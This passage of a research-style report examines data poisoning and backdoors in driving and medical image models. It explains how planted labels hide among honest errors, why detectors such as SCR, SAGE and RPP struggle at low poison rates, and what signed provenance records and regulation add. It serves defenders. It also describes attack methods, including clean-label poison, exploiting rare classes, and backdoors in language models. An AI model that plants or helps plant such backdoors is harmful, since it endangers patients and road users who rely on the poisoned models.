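Detection also depends on the reviewer suspecting an attack. A reviewer who mistakes a planted label for an accidental error will just correct it. The correction helps somewhat, because the model then learns from that image that a sticker on a stop sign doesn't matter. But it also hides the evidence, and nobody looks for the other 249 planted labels unless the company keeps the old label and asks why it was wrong.

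### Honest errors as cover

Accidental labeling errors are common enough to hide a few hundred planted ones. Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2025), in *From Label Error Detection to Correction*, had several people recheck the pedestrian labels in KITTI, the driving dataset that researchers used for the lidar attack. They found that at least 18% of the labels were missing or inaccurate. Existing software for finding label errors missed up to 66% of these errors.

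In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) rechecked seven classes and found 63,348 objects, compared with the 39,597 that the original annotators had labelled. Many of the extra objects are small or lie in areas that the original annotators deliberately left unlabelled, so the difference overstates the problem. A stricter count included only objects at least 40 pixels tall on which the new annotators largely agreed. By that count, 961 objects had no box (2.4% of the original number) and 479 had the wrong class (1.2%). An attacker who deleted the boxes of a few hundred cars would be adding to hundreds of clear, accidental omissions.

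Professional labelling doesn't prevent labelling errors. *A Survey on Autonomous Driving Datasets* (2024) lists the Lyft Level 5 dataset among those that specialised companies labelled to a high quality. Yet *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) reports errors in 32 of the 46 Lyft scenes that its researchers searched by hand. Their first internal audit had missed an unlabelled motorcycle close to the car.

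Labels in public X-ray collections can be much worse, because software usually extracts them from radiologists' reports. Agudelo-Londoño, Pino-Román and colleagues (2026), in *When Repository Labels Are Not Image-Level Truth*, had radiologists look at 2,160 studies from MIMIC-CXR, a widely used collection from a Boston hospital. The radiologists found an enlarged heart in 1,080, but only 14 of those had the label. In 95% of the unlabeled cases, the report didn't mention an enlarged heart at all, perhaps because the patient had come in for something else.

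Of the 1,998 studies labelled "No Finding", 979 showed an enlarged heart. That share would almost certainly be lower in the whole collection, because half of the studies in this sample showed an enlarged heart. The labels for fluid around the lungs were also more reliable. Still, *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that automatically extracted labels have substantial error rates, and that small checks by medical experts have often found that they don't match radiologists' labels. An attacker who wanted a model to miss a disease could plant false "healthy" labels in such data with little risk that anyone would find them unusual.

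Error rates also vary between findings in the same dataset. In *Large Language Model-Assisted Cleaning of Report-Derived Labels*, Yamagishi, Takamatsu and colleagues (2026) used the language model GPT-5.4 to extract labels from 24,434 chest CT reports and compared them with the existing labels. The two sets agreed 96.4% of the time overall, but only 79.4% for enlarged lymph nodes. Radiologists reviewed a sample of 99 lymph-node disagreements and judged GPT-5.4 correct in 91. This check would help catch labels that someone had changed in a database, but it would miss falsified reports or altered scans because it compares labels only with the report text.

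A company that pays radiologists to outline every finding should have far fewer errors than these public collections, but even a low rate of accidental errors makes a small number of planted ones hard to detect. If 1% of the labels in a million-image dataset are wrong by accident, there are 10,000 errors, and planting another 250 raises the error rate from 1% to 1.025%. In a review of 10,000 images, the number of accidental errors would typically vary by about ten up or down by chance, while the planted ones would add two or three. To detect the increase with reasonable confidence, the developer would have to check more than 600,000 images and know the accidental error rate exactly.

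A developer who counts errors by type could, however, notice a pattern in the planted errors that the overall error rate does not show. If the 10,000 honest errors were spread evenly over 50 kinds of confusion, there would be 200 of each kind, and labelling 250 stop signs as speed limits would raise one of those counts to 450. The developer would have to check a large part of the dataset to see this.

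### What suppliers check in practice

Many companies probably don't keep such counts. Saeeda and colleagues identified 18 types of annotation error in interviews across the automotive supply chain, and two are especially relevant to poisoning. One is a missing feedback loop, where annotators don't hear about their mistakes and keep repeating them. The other is limited review and logging, where a company checks too few labels and keeps too little record of how people decided on them.

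One expert told Saeeda and colleagues that manual review was "not economically viable" for such large amounts of data. Another described annotation companies that aimed for 95% accuracy and checked it by hand. In a million labels, that target allows 50,000 errors, which is 200 times the 250 that an attacker might plant.

In the 2025 study of KITTI pedestrians, the most reliable review method Penquitt and colleagues tried took about 125 seconds of human work per box, because it combined dozens of short answers from different people. At that rate, checking a million street scenes with 30 objects each would take about a million hours. A single quick look at each box would be much faster but less reliable.

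Some honest labelling errors have the same structure as a backdoor. An expert in the supply-chain interviews described systematic mislabelling of subsets such as red cars, and suggested that supervisors might have interpreted the instructions differently. A model trained on those labels could learn to associate red with the wrong class, just as it could learn to associate a sticker with "speed limit". A company that found a planted pattern might also attribute it to differing interpretations of the instructions. The interviews don't show how common these problems are, but they give reason to doubt that an annotation supplier would recognise an attack.

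### Second opinions

Having three people label each image independently and using the majority label protects well against one dishonest annotator. The protection is weaker if later annotators see the first label. In a 2026 study, Penquitt and colleagues compared answers with and without a suggested class. In Cityscapes, another driving dataset, annotators were about 6 percentage points more likely to choose a class when it was suggested, but there was no such effect in KITTI. Comparing labels also can't reveal a trigger added to an image before annotation, since all the annotators see the same altered image.

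Medical developers often ask specialists to settle doubtful cases. In *A feature pyramid classifier for Trypanosoma cruzi in smartphone blood smear microscopy*, three epidemiologists reread 84 images without seeing the original labels, and all three agreed on 69. The set included 44 images for which the model's prediction had differed from the label, and the panel overturned nine of those labels. Reviewing such disagreements is an efficient way to find honest errors, but a model that has learned a backdoor will tend to predict the planted labels, so the poisoned images may never reach the panel.

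The same study shows why a developer should also send specialists some images on which the model and the original label agree. The panel reread 20 images that were negative according to both, and disagreed on five of them. A random selection of this kind gives poisoned scans some chance of a second reading, although specialists would still confirm the label of a clean-label poisoned scan.

### Held-out tests and independent data

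A held-out test measures a model's accuracy on samples it did not train on. It normally misses a backdoor because accuracy on clean images barely changes and few, if any, of the test images contain the trigger. If the developer creates the test set by splitting the collected data at random, the backdoor can even raise the measured accuracy. A test set with a tenth of the million images would include about 25 of the 250 poisoned ones, and a backdoored model would score as correct on those when it predicts the attacker's labels.

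Random splits can make test scores misleading even without an attacker. Babu, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Data Leakage in Automotive Perception*, interviewed ten practitioners at a carmaker about data leakage, in which the same or very similar images end up in both the training and test sets. One engineer had combined images from several vehicles and randomly assigned 70% to training and 30% to validation. Such a split can put nearly identical frames from one drive in both sets, so the model scores well by memorizing scenes. Practitioners who had encountered leakage in industry said they had found it in pilot projects, well before production.

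To find leakage, the practitioners use software to compare images, group recordings by GPS position and distrust results that seem too good. One recommended a fixed test set from entirely different locations. Babu and colleagues studied accidental leakage, but such a test set would also exclude most scenes that an attacker staged beside one road. It wouldn't help against an annotation supplier that labels both sets. To guard against that, the developer needs test labels from a different supplier or its own staff.

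Even an independent test set with correct labels reveals a backdoor only if it contains the trigger or something similar. It won't contain an arbitrary patch of pixels, but it may contain luggage on a car roof or pen marks on skin. Suppose a test set has 100,000 cars, 50 with luggage on the roof, and a backdoored detector misses 40 of those 50. The share of all cars missed rises by only 0.04 percentage points. Engineers who checked cars with roof luggage separately would see that the detector missed 80% of them, but they would first have to think of that category or look for what the missed cars have in common.

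Developers often test medical models on data from another hospital, but a poor score there is weak evidence of poisoning. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* reports that one model trained on the MIMIC-CXR X-ray collection scored 0.88 on test images from that collection but 0.50, no better than guessing, on images from CheXpert, another large collection. Differences in patients, equipment and image processing can cause such drops without any attack. A drop that large would hide a few dozen extra errors from a backdoor, so developers would have to check whether the failed cases share a mark or pattern unrelated to the disease.

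## Can statistical detectors find a few hundred poisoned samples?

Statistical detectors can find a few hundred poisoned samples in the small public datasets that researchers use, and the best ones catch nearly all of them. In a dataset of a million images, they would also flag thousands of clean images. A detector scores each training sample for suspicion, usually with the help of a model trained on the suspect data, and flags the samples that pass a threshold. Unlike a human reviewer, it can score the whole dataset and react to triggers that people can't see.

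### 10,235 flags for 250 poisoned samples

Suppose that a detector catches 95% of poisoned samples and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. In a million samples with 250 poisoned, it flags:

0.95 × 250 + 0.01 × 999,750 = 237.5 + 9,997.5 = 10,235

Only about 238 of the flagged samples, or one in 43, are poisoned. The detector is still useful, since only one sample in 4,000 is poisoned in the whole dataset. But for half of its flags to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one clean sample in 4,200.

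The developer can discard everything flagged or have people recheck it. Discarding removes 1% of the data and leaves 12 or 13 poisoned samples. Detectors flag unusual samples, so the discarded data can include clean but rare cases, such as an overturned lorry at night or a scan of a rare tumour. Discarding would be well worth it if the clean samples lost were ordinary, but the developer may have paid extra to collect these rare ones.

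At a minute each, rechecking takes one person about 170 hours, a small amount of work for a carmaker. Reviewers may also mistake poisoned samples for clean ones, which is the larger problem. If the poisoned samples had wrong labels and reviewers did as well as the inspectors in Zeng and colleagues' experiment, who caught 89%, they would catch about 211 of the 238, and 39 poisoned samples would remain in the dataset. Those inspectors mostly missed clean-label poison, and with poison of that kind reviewers would return more than 200 of the 238 to the training set, so discarding the samples is safer than rechecking them.

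Smaller datasets make this much easier. With 20 poisoned scans in 5,000, the same detector would flag about 69 scans, 19 of them poisoned, and a radiologist could reread them all in a day or two.

Knowing which source supplied each image also helps, even when most flags are wrong. In the earlier example of 50 hospitals with 20,000 images each, the hospital that supplied all the poison would have about 435 flags, while each of the others would have about 200, give or take 14 by chance. The developer could see which hospital to investigate before confirming any poisoned image. In practice, honest hospitals would differ by more than chance because their scanners and patients differ, so a high count would be a reason to investigate a hospital but not enough to accuse it.

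### Outliers inside the model

The oldest detectors use the features that a model computes from each image. When a stop sign with a sticker is labeled "speed limit", the model puts it in that class because of the sticker, so its features may differ from those of real speed-limit signs.

Spectral signatures, a method from 2018, finds the direction v in which the features of a class vary most. It then scores each sample by how far its features h lie from the class average along that direction:

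suspicion = ((h − class average) · v)²

Activation clustering, from the same year, sorts the features of each class into two groups and flags the smaller group. Both methods work if the poison is the main source of variation within the class. In a class of 50,000 images with 250 poisoned, the difference between day and night could easily cause more variation than the poison does.

The results of statistical detectors depend heavily on the experiment. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) poisoned 1.5% of CIFAR-10. In one set-up, the backdoored model classified only 20% of triggered images correctly. Cleaning the data with activation clustering left accuracy on these images at 20%, and cleaning it with spectral signatures raised accuracy to 31%. Yet in *RPP*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) report that activation clustering caught 98% of the poison from a patch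 attack on the same dataset.

SPECTRE (2021) rescales the features so that ordinary variation is about equal in every direction, which helps a small unusual group stand out. In a comparison by Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SCR*, it caught 86% of the poisoned samples on CIFAR-10 and 66% on two datasets with more classes. That test gave SPECTRE the attacker's class and the number of poisoned samples, which a real defender would not know.

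### Comparison with neighbours and clean references

Another approach compares each sample with similar ones. Deep k-NN (2020) flags a sample if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours. Later methods compare the data with a verified clean set, which can be expensive. De-Pois (2021) assumes the developer has verified 20% of the training data, or 10,000 images for CIFAR-10.

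SCR, published in November 2026, needs 30 verified images per class. For each training image, it finds the mixture of clean images from the same class that best reproduces the image's features, then subtracts it:

residual = features of the image − features of the best clean mixture

A mixture of clean night scenes can reproduce most of a new night scene, but the attacker's sticker appears in no clean sign, so a mixture of clean signs leaves it behind as a residual. Unusual clean samples also leave residuals, so SCR looks for many residuals in one class that point in the same direction. It removes samples only from classes where this shared shift is far stronger than in other classes.

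In each of 30 tests covering 12 kinds of attack, SCR caught at least 98% of the poisoned images. On average, it wrongly flagged 2% of the clean images in CIFAR-10 and less than 0.5% in the two datasets with more classes. On every dataset, each of the eight older detectors missed more than a fifth of the poisoned images in at least one attack. When Yang and colleagues removed the flagged images and retrained, the average attack success rate fell below 1%.

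These are the best results of any detector discussed here, but SCR depends heavily on the step that picks out suspicious classes. Without it, SCR wrongly flagged between 47% and 63% of clean images. The step compares each class with the median of all classes. Many medical models have exactly two classes, such as "tumour" and "no tumour". Both are then equally far from the median, so under the published formula neither can reach the default threshold, and SCR would flag nothing.

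The false alarms are also almost entirely in the attacked class. In one test with 100 classes, SCR wrongly flagged 0.11% of all clean images but about one in eight of those in the attacked class. If that class were a rare disease, losing that many clean images could be serious.

A curated pipeline makes the verified set easier to obtain. A carmaker can film the reference images with its own cars and have its own staff label them, so no supplier handles them. But the set can still be large. At thirty images per class, ten classes need 300 images and 200 classes need 6,000, which was 6% of the dataset in that experiment.

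### Training procedures that make poison stand out

Models often learn a backdoor sooner than they learn ordinary classes, because a fixed trigger is simpler than the varied features of a class such as dogs. Poisoned samples therefore tend to have a low loss, meaning the model predicts their labels well. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) exploits this by strengthening the backdoor. The developer trains a model on all the data, keeps the half with the lowest loss and trains the model to get the other half wrong. After this, the samples with the lowest loss include a higher share of poison. Repeating the process produces a model that has mostly learned the backdoor. The developer uses this model to find the poison, then trains a new one on the remaining data.

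This method would have difficulty isolating a few hundred poisoned samples in a million. Getting from a million samples to about 490 would take 11 halvings, and even if every poisoned sample survived every round, only about half of the final group would be poisoned. Driving data also contains thousands of nearly identical frames of empty road, which are probably as easy to learn as the trigger.

Confusion training, a detection method from 2023, adds clean samples with random labels, which prevents the model from learning the ordinary classes but leaves the link between the trigger and its label intact. Samples whose labels the model still predicts correctly are suspicious. In Yang and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the method caught all the poisoned samples in four attacks and none in two others.

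Some methods in this family compare samples within each training batch. Lin and colleagues point out that at low poison rates a batch may contain no poisoned samples. If 250 of a million samples are poisoned, only about 6% of 256-sample batches would contain any.

### Rebuilding the trigger from the finished model

A developer can also examine the finished model instead of the data. In trigger reconstruction, a program searches for a change t that makes the model F assign almost any clean input x to a suspected class y:

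t = the change that minimises Σ L(F(x + t), y) over the clean inputs

If an unusually small change to inputs is enough to make the model predict one particular class, the model may have a backdoor. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) describes a repair in which the developer adds the reconstructed trigger to training samples, keeps their correct labels, and retrains the model so that it learns to ignore the trigger.

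Searching the trained model for a trigger avoids the base-rate problem, because the developer tests one model instead of a million samples. The number of poisoned samples also matters less, as long as the model learned the backdoor. But the search has to find the trigger. *CSO-LLM* (2026) tested reconstruction on language models and found that several older methods recovered a one-token trigger in some set-ups and missed it in others. They did much worse on the three-token trigger "Tell me seriously". An attacker's traffic cones would probably be even harder to reconstruct, because they can be seen from any distance and angle.

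Other tests look for abnormal behaviour in the whole model. *HalluProbe* (2026) detects backdoors in image-language models, and its accuracy rose quickly at the low poison rates where the attacks started to work. A detector like this would miss only backdoors that barely function. However, the experiment included only poisoned models, so it could not measure the false-alarm rate. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes tests on language models in which a program reconstructs a trigger and the attacker's intended output, then checks how often the trigger produces that output on ordinary prompts.

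Inspecting a model cannot always reveal a backdoor, even in theory. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) showed that a malicious trainer can build a backdoor that only someone with a secret key can use, while the model looks exactly like an honestly trained one. The attacker controls the training and not just some of the data, so the result applies more to doctored pretrained weights or a dishonest contractor than to an annotation supplier.

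### Screening inputs in use

The last chance to catch a backdoor is when someone uses the trigger. STRIP, from 2019, alters each incoming image and checks whether the model's answer changes. The alterations soon make an ordinary stop sign hard to recognise, but a strong trigger may keep producing the attacker's answer despite them.

CleanSight, which Zhang and colleagues built to defend models that answer questions about pictures, examines the model's attention instead. They found that a trigger shifts attention from the question to the part of the image that contains the trigger. Altering the picture's pixels barely weakened the backdoor, but spreading attention evenly over the image removed it, even with the trigger still visible. CleanSight measures the ratio of attention on the image to attention on the text and compares it with the ratio for clean inputs. If the difference is abnormally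 large, it stops the model from using the parts of the image that receive the most attention.

A typical threshold for CleanSight is the 99th percentile of clean inputs, so it would flag about 1% of ordinary images. At ten frames a second, that is six false alarms a minute. A car can't brake for each one, and if it instead ignored the most prominent part of each flagged image, it could ignore a pedestrian. Screening suits hospitals better. A hospital that analyses 10,000 scans would send about 100 to a radiologist for an extra look, and an attacker would also have to fool the radiologist.

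### SAGE: starting from two confirmed poisoned samples

A detector that has only verified clean samples for reference must treat any sample that differs from them as suspicious. In *SAGE*, Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026) also give the detector a few confirmed poisoned samples. Their standard set for CIFAR-10 contains 22 images: two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones.

They first train a network on CIFAR-100, a separate dataset, to give images of the same class similar features. This takes about half an hour, and the same network then serves for other datasets. SAGE compares each training image with the 22 verified ones and calculates a score:

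poison score = Σ exp(τ × similarity) over the poisoned examples ÷ Σ exp(τ × similarity) over all the examples

The number τ controls how much extra weight the most similar examples get in the score. SAGE removes an image if its score is at least 0.5. It doesn't train anything on the 22 images, so it can't memorise them. It scores 50,000 images in four minutes.

The main tests used targeted clean-label attacks, which need no trigger. With 500 poisoned images in CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 on average and cut the attacks' success rates, which had ranged from 15% to 100%, to at most 5%. It removed 769 to 995 images, of which 35% to 51% were clean. An older method, EPIC, matched SAGE's 5% attack success rate in one test but removed about 20,000 images, or 40% of the dataset.

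SAGE did less well against backdoors. At best, it cut the attack success rate from 91% to 13%, but three other backdoors still worked 27%, 34% and 46% of the time. In a targeted attack on Tiny ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes, it found only 126 of 250 poisoned images, but the attack's success rate still fell from 30% to 10%. A detector may therefore not have to find every poisoned image to weaken an attack.

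About half of the images SAGE flagged on CIFAR-10 were poisoned, because poisoned images made up 1% of the dataset. SAGE wrongly flagged 0.5% to 1% of the clean images. At that rate, a million images would produce roughly 5,000 to 10,000 false alarms, about as many as in the example at the start.

The developer also needs two confirmed poisoned samples, which are hard to find by chance. If 250 images in a million are poisoned, reviewers would have to look at about 8,000 to find two, assuming they recognise every one. If they recognise only 14%, as with clean-label poison, they would have to look at about 57,000. SAGE is therefore most useful for finding the rest of the poison after someone has discovered an attack.

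The clean examples need to cover every class. When Han and colleagues picked them at random instead of taking two from each class, SAGE removed roughly ten times as many clean images. They did not test medical images, but they warn that a feature network trained on everyday photographs may do worse on them. A medical developer could perhaps train the network on scans from other sources, provided those scans were clean.

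### Rare cases are easier to poison

Experiments usually use the same number of images for every class, but real datasets are rarely so balanced. In *RPP*, Lin and colleagues tested an attack on a dataset of handwritten digits in which one class was far more common than the rest. They kept all the zeros but only one in 200 images of the other digits, then added a trigger to 18 of those rarer images and labelled them as zeros. The poisoned images made up only 0.3% of the dataset, but the attack succeeded more than 95% of the time.

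That rate understates how much the attacker changed. The reduced dataset had about 270 rare digits, so the attacker altered one in 15 of them. In another test, a moderately strong trigger at a 0.3% poison rate succeeded 39% of the time on the balanced dataset and 99.5% of the time on the imbalanced one. The balanced dataset contained about 180 poisoned images and the imbalanced one about 18, so neither the count nor the overall rate predicted the result. The share of rare images that the attacker altered may be a better guide. The model's existing bias towards the common class also helps the attacker. A trigger too weak to work reliably still succeeded 36% of the time on the imbalanced data and 14% of the time on the balanced data.

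For a rare disease, the common class is "healthy", so the attack produces missed diagnoses, which are more dangerous than false alarms. A specialist hospital may supply a large share of the cases of one disease, so someone there might need to alter far fewer scans than the size of the dataset suggests. Those scans would be labelled "healthy", so a panel that reread every scan labelled with the disease would never see them.

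On the road, the equivalent would be an overturned lorry or a wrong-way driver labelled as ordinary traffic. Carmakers deliberately collect rare scenes, so their datasets are less imbalanced than real traffic, which should help. Correcting for rarity during training isn't enough by itself. When Lin and colleagues did this on CIFAR-10 with a 200-to-1 imbalance, the attack success rate fell only from 99.7% to 94.3%.

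### RPP: testing each sample with noise

Many older detectors compare a sample with the rest of its class, which doesn't work well when a class has only a handful of members. RPP tests each sample separately. The developer trains a preliminary model on the suspect data, adds random noise to an image three times and measures how much the model's probabilities change:

RPP score = average, over the noisy copies, of the largest change in any class's probability

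If noise lowers the model's confidence in an ordinary stop sign from 95% to 60%, the score is at least 0.35. If a sticker makes the model read the sign as "speed limit" and noise lowers its confidence only from 99% to 97%, the score may be only 0.02. RPP therefore flags images with unusually low scores. To set the threshold, the developer scores 100 clean images and takes roughly the fifth-lowest score.

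The table shows results for a patch attack on CIFAR-10. Each cell gives the share of poisoned images caught, then the share of clean images wrongly flagged.

| Detector | Balanced classes | 100-to-1 imbalance | 200-to-1 imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 93%, 6% | 30%, 5% | 0%, 0% |
| Activation clustering | 98%, 3% | 39%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| Confusion training | 94%, 9% | 0%, 14% | 0%, 3% |
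| STRIP | 99%, 10% | 50%, 22% | 19%, 20% |
| RPP | 99%, 6% | 100%, 9% | 83%, 14% |

RPP performs best on imbalanced data, but its lead is smaller for other attacks. Against nine other triggers at an imbalance of 200 to 1, it caught between 42% and 76% of the poisoned samples. On a naturally imbalanced set of wildlife photographs, it caught 75% to 87% and wrongly flagged 11% to 24% of the clean images. Even the 6% false alarm rate in the balanced test would mean about 60,000 false alarms in a million images.

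Lin and colleagues prove that the false-alarm rate should be at most α + 1/(n + 1), where α is the chosen error rate and n is the number of clean reference images. With their settings of 5% and 100 images, the limit is about 6%, yet the rate reached 25% in their main tests. The proof assumes that the reference images and the inspected clean images are interchangeable. They probably weren't, because the preliminary model had trained on the inspected images but not on the references. Models tend to be more confident about images they have trained on, so noise changes those predictions less and more of the images fall below the threshold. The limit held when the researchers tested clean images they had kept out of training.

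The paper also offers a certificate, a condition under which RPP is supposed to be guaranteed to detect a poisoned sample:

trigger size ≥ σ × (Φ⁻¹(p − ζ) − Φ⁻¹(q))

Here σ is the strength of the noise, p is the model's confidence in the attacker's class when the trigger is present, and ζ is an upper limit on the sample's score, which the researchers estimate with the detection threshold. The number q is an upper limit on the chance that noise alone makes the model assign the clean image to the attacker's class, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations. With σ = 1, p = 0.99, ζ = 0.29 and q = 0.05, the trigger's size must be at least 2.2. A white three-by-three-pixel square on a black background has a size of 3, which is above this minimum.

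But the published proof shows only that a poisoned sample with a score below the limit must have a trigger at least this large. It doesn't guarantee that every sample with such a trigger will score below the limit. A developer would also have to know the trigger to calculate its size. The case for RPP therefore rests on its test results rather than the certificate.

### The lowest poison rates tested

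| Detector | Dataset | Poisoned samples | Poison caught | Clean samples wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCR | CIFAR-100 | 50 (0.1%) | 100% | 0.1% |
| SCR | Tiny ImageNet | 200 (0.2%) | 100% | 0.6% |
| Confusion training | Tiny ImageNet | 250 (0.25%) | 0% | 1.7% |
| SAGE | Tiny ImageNet | 250 (0.25%) | 50% | 0.06% |
| RPP | Digits, 200-to-1 imbalance | About 18 (0.3%) | 90% to 100% | 15% to 20% |

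The best detectors can therefore find even 50 poisoned images. However, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet have only 500 images per class, so the poison in the first four rows made up 10% to 50% of the attacked class. If a driving dataset had 50,000 speed-limit signs, 250 poisoned ones would be 0.5% of the class, and a shared shift in their features would be much harder to detect. The RPP test used a similarly small share, with 18 poisoned images making up about 0.3% of the zeros, but its false-alarm rate was far higher.

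None of these tests used medical scans or street scenes with several labelled objects. Attackers who know which detector a developer uses can also adapt their poison to it, so detectors may perform worse in practice than they did in these tests.

### Backdoors and natural features

Khaddaj and colleagues raise a more basic objection to detection. They argue that, without further assumptions, nothing in the data distinguishes a backdoor from a natural feature. They pasted hats onto pictures of cats and kept the correct labels, and the trained model then tended to classify other animals in hats as cats. The poisoned pictures were plausible, and someone who happened to collect many photographs of cats in hats could have produced the same dataset.

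A model can have a backdoor that nobody planted. For example, models trained on ImageNet tend to classify a picture of something else as "tennis ball" when someone adds a small tennis ball to it.

Every detector therefore relies on an assumption about what makes poison different. Spectral signatures and activation clustering assume that it has distinctive features inside the model. Trigger reconstruction often assumes that the trigger is small, which a hat is not. Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. They define the strength of a feature by how much one more example of it changes the model:

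strength at k examples = g(k + 1) − g(k)

Here g(k) is the model's average performance on samples with the feature when its training set contains k such samples. The argument for this assumption is that a planted trigger weaker than some natural feature would be a worse backdoor than that feature, so there would be no reason to single out the trigger.

To measure strength, the researchers trained 100,000 models on random subsets of CIFAR-10 for each set-up, which would be impractical for a carmaker to repeat on its own data. After they removed the most suspicious 10% of images, or 20% in one set-up, models trained on the remaining images classified 83% to 85% of triggered images correctly in all eight set-ups. But in the set-ups with 1.5% poison, at least 85% of the removed images were clean. In one set-up with 5% poison, the assumption failed at first because the models had already seen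 so many poisoned images that one more made no difference. The researchers had to train on smaller subsets of the data.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024) formalized a similar argument in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*. They proved that no detector can work against every possible attacker without some knowledge of the attack, unless the data can take only very few values. They stress that detection can still succeed in specific situations.

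Curation can supply some of the missing knowledge. A developer who knows where each picture came from can check whether all the cats in hats came from one supplier, and its own staff can film or label a comparison set. The developer may also want to remove a harmful feature whatever its origin. If a model treats pen marks on skin as a sign of cancer, the developer needs to correct it whether or not someone planted the association, and adding correctly labelled photographs with pen marks would help either way. But the developer can't decide from the images alone whether to stop buying from the supplier, because an honest supplier could have sent exactly the same pictures.

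## What do provenance records and regulation add?

Provenance records let a developer check that nobody has altered a dataset since it was signed, and find every sample from a source that turns out to be dishonest. They can't show that the dataset was free of poisoned samples when it was signed. Regulators have started to name data poisoning as a risk, but they mostly ask for documents, and the security tests they mention would rarely find a backdoor.

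### How a signed record works

The developer computes a hash of each file and lists the hashes in a manifest, together with where each file came from. Here is part of an invented manifest for one picture of a stop sign:

| File | Hash (shortened) | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Original image | 7c1e… | Test car 12 |
| Label: "stop" | b04a… | Supplier A, annotator 31 |
| Resized image | e93d… | Made from 7c1e… by the resizing program |

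The developer then signs the manifest with a secret key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature:

signature = sign(secret key, hash of the manifest)

If an intruder changes the stored label to "speed limit", the label's hash will no longer match the manifest. The intruder can edit the manifest as well, but can't produce a valid signature for it without the secret key. Checking a million five-megabyte images takes less than three hours on a computer that hashes 500 megabytes a second. The NSA and its partner agencies recommend verifying the database's certificate every time a training run opens the database. If the check fails, they advise the developer to abort the run and audit the whole database.

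Each label needs its own hash, because a developer who hashes only images would miss any attack that changes only labels. Each resized copy needs one too. The NSA advises storing every permanently resized or cropped version as a new entry with its changes documented. Reviewers could then check the resized copies for hidden cones like those in the lane-detection attack.

Datasets change for good reasons, so a developer also needs a record of revisions. NSA recommends that whoever makes a change signs it, and that the developer keeps the changes in a ledger to which people can only add. A common way to build such a ledger is to include the previous entry's hash in each new one:

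entry hash = hash(this change + previous entry's hash)

Anyone who rewrites entry 40 of 1,000 must recompute the hashes of all later entries. A computer can do that in well under a second, so the chain protects the record only if someone outside the attacker's control holds a copy of the latest hash. An employee who can edit both the ledger and every copy of it could still hide a change.

Access logs record which account opened or changed each file, and when. They identify accounts, not people, so an attacker using stolen credentials can make the wrong employee look responsible. Each version of a versioned dataset, such as "version 7", is a fixed list of files with its own signed manifest. A developer that records which version each model was trained on can later identify the released models trained on a given sample.

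### What a valid signature leaves open

A signature, like a plain hash, can't reveal poison added before the data was signed. A camera that signs each picture on capture starts the protection earlier, but it would also sign a picture of a scene that an attacker had staged.

| Who adds the poison | Does signing stop it? | How the record helps afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder in storage, after signing | Usually | Shows which files changed |
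| Employee with a signing key | No | Shows whose key signed the change |
| Annotation supplier | No | Finds the same annotator's other labels |
| Contributing hospital | No | Finds the hospital's other scans |
| Someone who stages a scene | No | Finds other recordings of the same place |
| Provider of pretrained weights | No, unless someone swapped the file later | Finds every model built on those weights |

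Against insiders and suppliers, the record is therefore useful mainly for tracing the poison.

### Removing a source and retraining

Suppose a medical company discovers that one of its 50 hospitals supplied altered scans. The hospital joined in version 4 of the dataset, and the company now uses version 9. The manifests show that versions 1 to 3 contain none of the hospital's scans, so the company could temporarily go back to a model trained on one of those versions while it creates version 10 without the hospital's files and trains a new model on it.

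The company also has to find everything derived from those files, such as crops and synthetic images. In driving, the derived data can include labels, because models do part of the labelling. If a labelling model was trained on the poisoned images, the company has to recheck the labels it produced, including those on images from honest sources. A record that lists only original files would not show which images and labels were derived from them.

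The new model should start from weights saved before any training on the poisoned data, because a backdoor may fade only slowly under further training on clean scans. NSA also suggests adding enough clean data to outnumber a small amount of poison, so that the model "forgets" the poison, but extra clean data made little difference in the fine-tuning experiments of Souly and colleagues.

If an annotation supplier planted wrong labels, a carmaker can keep the images and pay someone else to relabel them instead of deleting everything the supplier labelled. This saves the rare scenes, which are expensive to replace.

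Records of origin can also limit the damage before anyone discovers an attack. The NSA recommends combining several distinct models, because poison may affect only some of them. A company with data from 50 hospitals could use the records to split it into five separate groups of ten hospitals, train a model on each group, and use the majority's answer. One dishonest hospital could then poison only one model, and the other four would normally outvote it. But each model would train on only a fifth of the data, which would probably reduce accuracy. The method also fails if all five models start from the same poisoned pretrained weights.

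### What a contract adds

A licence gives the developer permission to use the data, while a supplier contract can make the supplier liable for tampered data, give the developer the right to inspect records and premises, and require the supplier to vet staff, report break-ins and name its subcontractors. The contract can also require a separate account for each annotator, so that the developer can trace a bad label to a particular account and not just to the supplier.

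Liability gives the supplier's managers a reason to prevent tampering. It has much less effect on an annotator with a grudge, who won't pay the damages. A small supplier may also be unable to cover the cost of a vehicle recall. The developer would have to prove that the poison came from that supplier, which is easier with signed deliveries because they establish what the supplier handed over.

Vetting can reveal a false identity or a criminal record, but it is unlikely to identify someone who becomes resentful after a year in the job, like the labellers who reportedly spoiled data because they feared automation. Audit rights help only if the developer uses them, and an auditor will learn less from reading labellers' training certificates than from having a sample of their work relabelled.

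NSA suggests requiring providers of datasets and pretrained models to certify formally that their products contain no "known compromised data". The word "known" weakens this considerably, because a provider who never looked for poison could honestly sign. A more useful certificate would describe what the provider checked and how well the checks worked. The agencies also ask providers to attest to their filtering methods and supply test results where possible.

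### US rules for medical devices

The most detailed official text on poisoned medical AI, the US Food and Drug Administration's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025), is still a draft. It lists data poisoning among the threats to AI devices and also mentions attackers who embed backdoors during training or exploit biased pretrained models.

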